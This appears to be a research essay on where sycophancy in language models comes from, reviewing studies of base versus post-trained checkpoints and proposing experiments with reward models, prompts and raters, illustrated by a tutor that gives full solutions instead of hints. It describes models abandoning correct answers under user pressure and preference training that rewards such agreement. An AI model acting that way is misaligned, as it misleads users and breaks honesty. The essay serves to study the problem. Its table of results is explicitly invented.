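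The discussion that followed raised several possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's prompt had ended with the assistant starting to say "I believe the best answer is", which nostalgebraist had left out. Adding these words moved davinci from 53.7% to 56.7% and davinci-002 from 53.5% to 52.6%, changes far too small to account for the gap. Perez and colleagues had counted how often the agreeing answer was the more probable one, whereas nostalgebraist had averaged its probability. Switching to their measure gave very similar results.

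Another suspicion was that Anthropic's "base" model had been trained beyond pretraining. An earlier Anthropic project had trained its starting model to imitate a polite and helpful assistant, and the same training could have taught this model to agree. Perez replied that his team had not done this. Someone else pointed out that a base model continues whatever kind of text it is given, so it might agree with everyone when the text resembles one website and argue with everyone when it resembles another.

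None of this settled the matter. The two companies had trained on different text, which may be the real explanation, but outsiders couldn't check. A test of a base model on tutoring could run into the same problem. Whether or not it finds that the model already sends the roots, the result might depend on the prompt or on one company's data.

### Results from models with published stages

Open models have since made better comparisons possible. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model versions from five families on multiple-choice questions. They measured, in log-odds, how far the model's own answer led the one the user suggested and how much the suggestion reduced that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the reduction is at least as large as the lead.

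Post-training made the lead 2 to 20 times larger, so a released model can switch less often than its base model even if it gives the user's suggestion just as much weight. Similarly, a plea that shifts a tutor's preference by 2 will fail if the tutor favors the hint by 4, but succeed if it favors the hint by 1.

Yao and colleagues conclude that "sycophancy" covers two behaviors with different origins. When a claim came before the question, every base model already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. When the user objected after the model had answered ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right"), the base models mostly kept their answers, while every later version gave in more often than its base. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) also reports that four of five base models switched answers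 on far fewer question pairs than their later versions did, between 0.2% and 4% as many. The distinction reconciles many conflicting studies, but it can't explain the original dispute, because nostalgebraist used the same questions as Perez and colleagues.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages and found that most lineages already gave in to objections before this later training. Their method differed because they wrote the model's first verdict for it. In one case, someone has put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and the prewritten verdict is either that this was wrong or that it was acceptable. Perhaps a model gives up a verdict more easily when it didn't reach it itself.

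Their results also raise again the question of what counts as a base model. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, an opposing opinion raised the chance of abandoning the verdict by 0.24 at the end of the first stage of pretraining. Within the first 2,000 steps of the next stage, in which the developers added instruction data, the increase had grown to 0.59. A "base" model taken after that point has already been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text.

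Huang and Cai found that how much a model gave in on average was usually set before the later training, but which cases it gave in on mostly wasn't. For one version of Tülu 3, using the checkpoint after preference training to predict which cases the final model would give in on removed 85% of the remaining error. Using a model trained from the same base by a different route removed only 19%. Two stages with the same violation rate may therefore fail in different situations, so a test of role norms should compare them case by case.

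The choice of training stages to compare matters too. Yang and colleagues found that SmolLM3, a small open model, dropped correct answers under pressure in 65.9% of cases as a base model, 24.5% at an intermediate stage, and 53.4% after supervised fine-tuning. Comparing only the first and last figures would miss that supervised fine-tuning more than doubled the rate. They also warn that much of the fine-tuning data was written by other models that had already been through preference training. A fault that first appears at the supervised stage could therefore come from the preference comparisons used to train those other models.

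The best evidence about cause comes from an experiment that changed the comparisons used in preference training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that preference training raised the rate at which OLMo 3 7B abandoned correct answers from 12% to 32%. Much of the preference data consisted of pairs in which a large Qwen model's reply was always labeled better than a small Qwen model's reply. Training on only these pairs produced a rate of 35%, while reversing the labels produced a rate of 0.6%.

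Hardly any of the comparisons included a user correcting the model, and none included the model wrongly giving in. The large Qwen model was more sycophantic than the small one, and the student model picked this up from replies that looked neutral. A model acting as a tutor might lose a norm in the same way, from comparisons that have nothing to do with tutoring. But a rule chose the winning replies, not human raters, so the experiment shows that a training signal can cause sycophancy. It doesn't show that people's judgments do.

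Even the size of the effect is uncertain. Yang and colleagues measured a rise of only 3.3 percentage points at the same stage of OLMo 3 7B, with different questions and objections.

### Supplying the role and the history

In the second experiment, the model answers every case under four conditions: with the role, with the history, with both and with neither. The table shows invented results for three models. Each figure is the share of replies that break the tutor's norm.

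| Model | Neither | Role only | History only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 15% | 57% | 14% |
| B | 60% | 57% | 58% | 55% |
| B, before preference training | 62% | 24% | 59% | 20% |
| C | 60% | 45% | 50% | 12% |

Model A's violations fall from 60% to 15% once the prompt states the role, so its main problem was missing context. Model B still breaks the norm 55% of the time when it has both the role and the history. Before preference training, it did so only 20% of the time with the same information, which points to the training signal as the cause. If the earlier version had also broken the norm 55% of the time, the cause would have to lie in pretraining or supervised fine-tuning. If missing memory were the only problem, violations would drop sharply in the third column.

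Model C is harder to interpret. Adding the role alone removes 15 points and adding the history alone removes 10, but adding both removes 48. The history therefore accounts for 33 points if we add it second, but only 10 if we add it first. There is no correct way to divide the 48 points between missing context and missing memory, because the model needs both the role and the history to behave well.

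Model B's small improvement may also be noise. With 200 independent cases per condition, the standard error of the difference between 60% and 55% is about 5 points, about the same size as the difference itself. The difference between 55% and 20% is nearly eight standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

The wording of the role condition determines what it tests. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) gives models only the name of a role, such as "mother" or "judge", to separate the name's effect from that of a well-crafted prompt. A prompt that adds "tutors give hints, not answers" also supplies the norm, so researchers should test the name and the stated norm separately. If only the stated norm works, the model either didn't know the norm or didn't recall it from the word "tutor" alone.

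The history can reveal the role. For example, a transcript of yesterday's tutoring session makes it obvious that the model is a tutor. A plain record that the student solved questions 1 to 3 alone would reveal less. Researchers should also use an unrelated conversation of the same length as a control, because earlier experiments found that long prompts and short memory notes can each increase sycophancy.

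*PairPref* (2026) comes close to this design, though it concerns users' tastes instead of roles. It tests whether models apply a remembered preference only in situations where it fits, and it includes separate tests with the situation removed and with the memory removed. Seven of its eight models could tell the situations apart in multiple-choice questions. When they wrote their own answers, all eight usually applied the preference whether or not it fitted. Stricter instructions didn't solve this. A test of tutors should therefore score the replies they write, because a model that picks the hint from a list may still give the roots in its own reply.

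A model that passes might be following the stated role, or it might behave that way regardless. Reversing the norm, as *LUDIUS* did with house rules, can separate the two. In 56 of the 57 cases where a model followed the original rule, it also followed the reversed one. A school could similarly tell its tutor to give full solutions during revision week. *LUDIUS* acknowledges that the one failure doesn't prove the model preferred the original rule, since models also fail for unrelated reasons.

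A change in behavior also doesn't prove that the change was right. In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026), the stated role shifted a Gemini model's average rating of breaking the law by up to 21.7 points, but there was no answer key for how far it should have moved. Models also differ greatly in how much they respond to a change of role. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, compared models as advisers and as agents acting for a user. Between the two roles, DeepSeek v3.2 shifted by 0.071 on the benchmark's scale and GigaChat 2 Max by 0.461, so a result from one model may not apply to another.

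### Changing the role a reward model reads

The third experiment tests the reward model directly. Researchers write a hint and a full solution to the same question and have the reward model score both, first as replies from a tutor and then as entries in the solutions section of a textbook. The model's ranking should reverse between the two roles if the ranking in the practitioners' answer key does.

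If the ranking reverses between roles, the scores are sound for this norm, and a tutor that still sends the roots probably lacked context or memory, or never learned the norm well enough for training to strengthen it. If the full solution scores higher in both roles, the training signal is at fault. The researchers would then need to look at the comparisons behind the scores, because raters may have chosen full solutions for tutors, or they may have chosen hints and the reward model failed to learn from them.

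Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, compiled over 20,000 judgments of this kind to train and test reward models. In one pair, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response uses nutritional facts and the other discusses the food industry. A student writing for a nutrition class should prefer the first, and someone interested in economics the second. A reward model that ignores the context ranks the responses the same way both times, so it gets half of these judgments right. Existing reward models benefited from the context but sometimes failed to use it fully. Training on such pairs helped a great deal, and a 7-billion-parameter model then outperformed GPT-4 on the datasets tested.

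Their analysis also separates two kinds of error. Let $\Delta_c$ be the correct difference in score between the hint and the roots in the true role $c$, and let $\hat\Delta$ be the reward model's estimate. If the reward model has to guess the role and guesses $\hat c$, its error is at most

$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|.$$

Suppose the hint should score 2 higher for a tutor. The reward model scores it 1.5 higher when told the role, but 2 lower when it mistakes the tutor for a search engine. The first term is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the second is 1.5 − (−2) = 3.5, so 3.5 of the 4 points of error come from guessing the wrong role. Stating the role removes the second term, so the experiment measures only the first.

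The contexts in these pairs describe what a user wants, not who is answering, so the pairs don't test role norms. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote them, and the researchers made them easy to judge once the context was known. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) applies a similar reversal to a user's history. It keeps the two responses being compared fixed, swaps the preferred and rejected responses in the user's earlier choices, and counts how often the reward model changes its prediction. This test could be adapted to a student's earlier agreement to use hints.

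One correct ranking isn't enough to rule out a fault in the reward model. A few full solutions with very high scores could still dominate under strong optimization or when a developer selects the highest-scoring of many replies, so researchers should score many hints and many full solutions. They should also describe the role in different words, in case the reward model has learned to reward hints only when the word "tutor" appears.

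Companies rarely publish their reward models, and models trained with DPO don't have a separate one. But DPO has an implicit score, which Blank and colleagues give as

$$r(y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Anyone with the model's weights from before and after DPO can calculate it for the hint and the roots in each role.

### Hiding the role from raters

The fourth experiment most directly tests the skeptic's second premise, that raters use what they know about roles. Two groups of raters judge the same pairs of replies, but the researchers tell only one group which role the replies come from. The researchers then train two copies of the same model, one on each group's choices, and test both as tutors.

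Both copies should receive the role during training, so that only the raters' information differs. If the copy trained on the informed raters' judgments gives hints and the other gives the roots, the raters knew the norm but lacked the context to apply it. If both copies give the roots, the informed raters may not have known the norm, may have ignored it, or may have preferred the roots despite it. Repeating the ratings with experienced tutors would help show whether the raters lacked expertise. If both copies give hints, the uninformed raters may have inferred the role from the message, or the model's earlier training may have preserved the norm despite the ratings.

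Developers could train a third copy on the informed raters' choices but leave out the role. If it fails where the first copy succeeds, the information was lost when the developers stored the data, not when the raters judged it.

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, ran the rating half of this experiment with context about the user. They collected 2,700 human judgments on vague questions such as "Is coffee good for you?", some with added details, such as whether the user has high blood pressure. Agreement between people rose by about 3 to 5 percentage points with the context. Evaluators also relied less on style to justify their choices, and the context sometimes changed which of two models ranked higher.

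These results suggest that missing context affects comparisons. However, the informed evaluators first had to check each reply against every detail, which may explain part of the improvement. Malaviya and colleagues also didn't train models on the two sets of judgments, so we don't know whether the resulting models would differ too.

*ComPO* (2024) trained reward models on preferences from different Reddit communities, with and without the community's name as input. Only the reward model's input changed, so this corresponds to the comparison between the first copy and the third, not the one between informed and uninformed raters.

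Inconsistent ratings could hide a real effect. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same reply 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time if they had called it slightly better. Suppose that people have a stable preference, ignore ties, and let $q$ be the probability that a judgment matches it. Two judgments then agree with probability

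$$q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

For slight preferences, $q$ is about 0.71. At this value, errors shrink any difference between two groups to $2q-1$, or about 0.41, of its true size. If telling raters about the role raised the share who truly prefer the hint by 30 percentage points, the share who choose it would rise by only about 12. A small study could easily miss this rise, which would make it look as if raters ignore roles.

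The opposite mistake could also occur, because raters who see the word "tutor" in large letters may guess what the researchers want and choose hints more often than they would at work. Showing the informed group the role among several other details might reduce this problem, but giving the other group an equally prominent, irrelevant detail would not remove it.

### Why one test is not enough

After any one experiment, at least two causes may remain possible, partly because the causes produce one another. Raters who don't know the role create a faulty training signal, and a model trained on that signal may then ignore the role when a school states it in the prompt. The second experiment would correctly show that the prompt doesn't help, but only the fourth could reveal that the original cause was missing context.

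A failed prompt doesn't prove missing knowledge either, since a model can have learned a norm without applying it. If the same model can pick the hint from a list, or gives hints after developers correct only the reward scores, it probably already had the knowledge. A successful prompt doesn't show that the training signal was sound, because a strongly worded instruction can compensate for a bad signal.

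Shapira and colleagues similarly criticize research on sycophancy because most of the evidence is observational and often fails to separate the learned reward scores from the optimization that acts on them. To test this for tutoring, researchers could train copies of one model with two different reward models, one that favors hints from tutors and one that favors full solutions, each at low and high optimization pressure. If violations rise only with the second reward model, and rise further under higher pressure, the scores are causing the change.

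Reversing the labels, as Blank and colleagues did, would take less work. It would show that comparisons can make a tutor send the roots, but not that they did so in a product that a school already uses. To show that, researchers would need the product's own checkpoints, comparisons and reward model. The evidence that the training signal was at fault would be strong if the product followed the tutor's norm before preference training and broke it afterwards, with the role and history supplied each time, and if its reward model preferred the roots even when its input identified the responder as a tutor. The evidence would be stronger still if retraining on corrected comparisons, with nothing else changed, brought the hints back.
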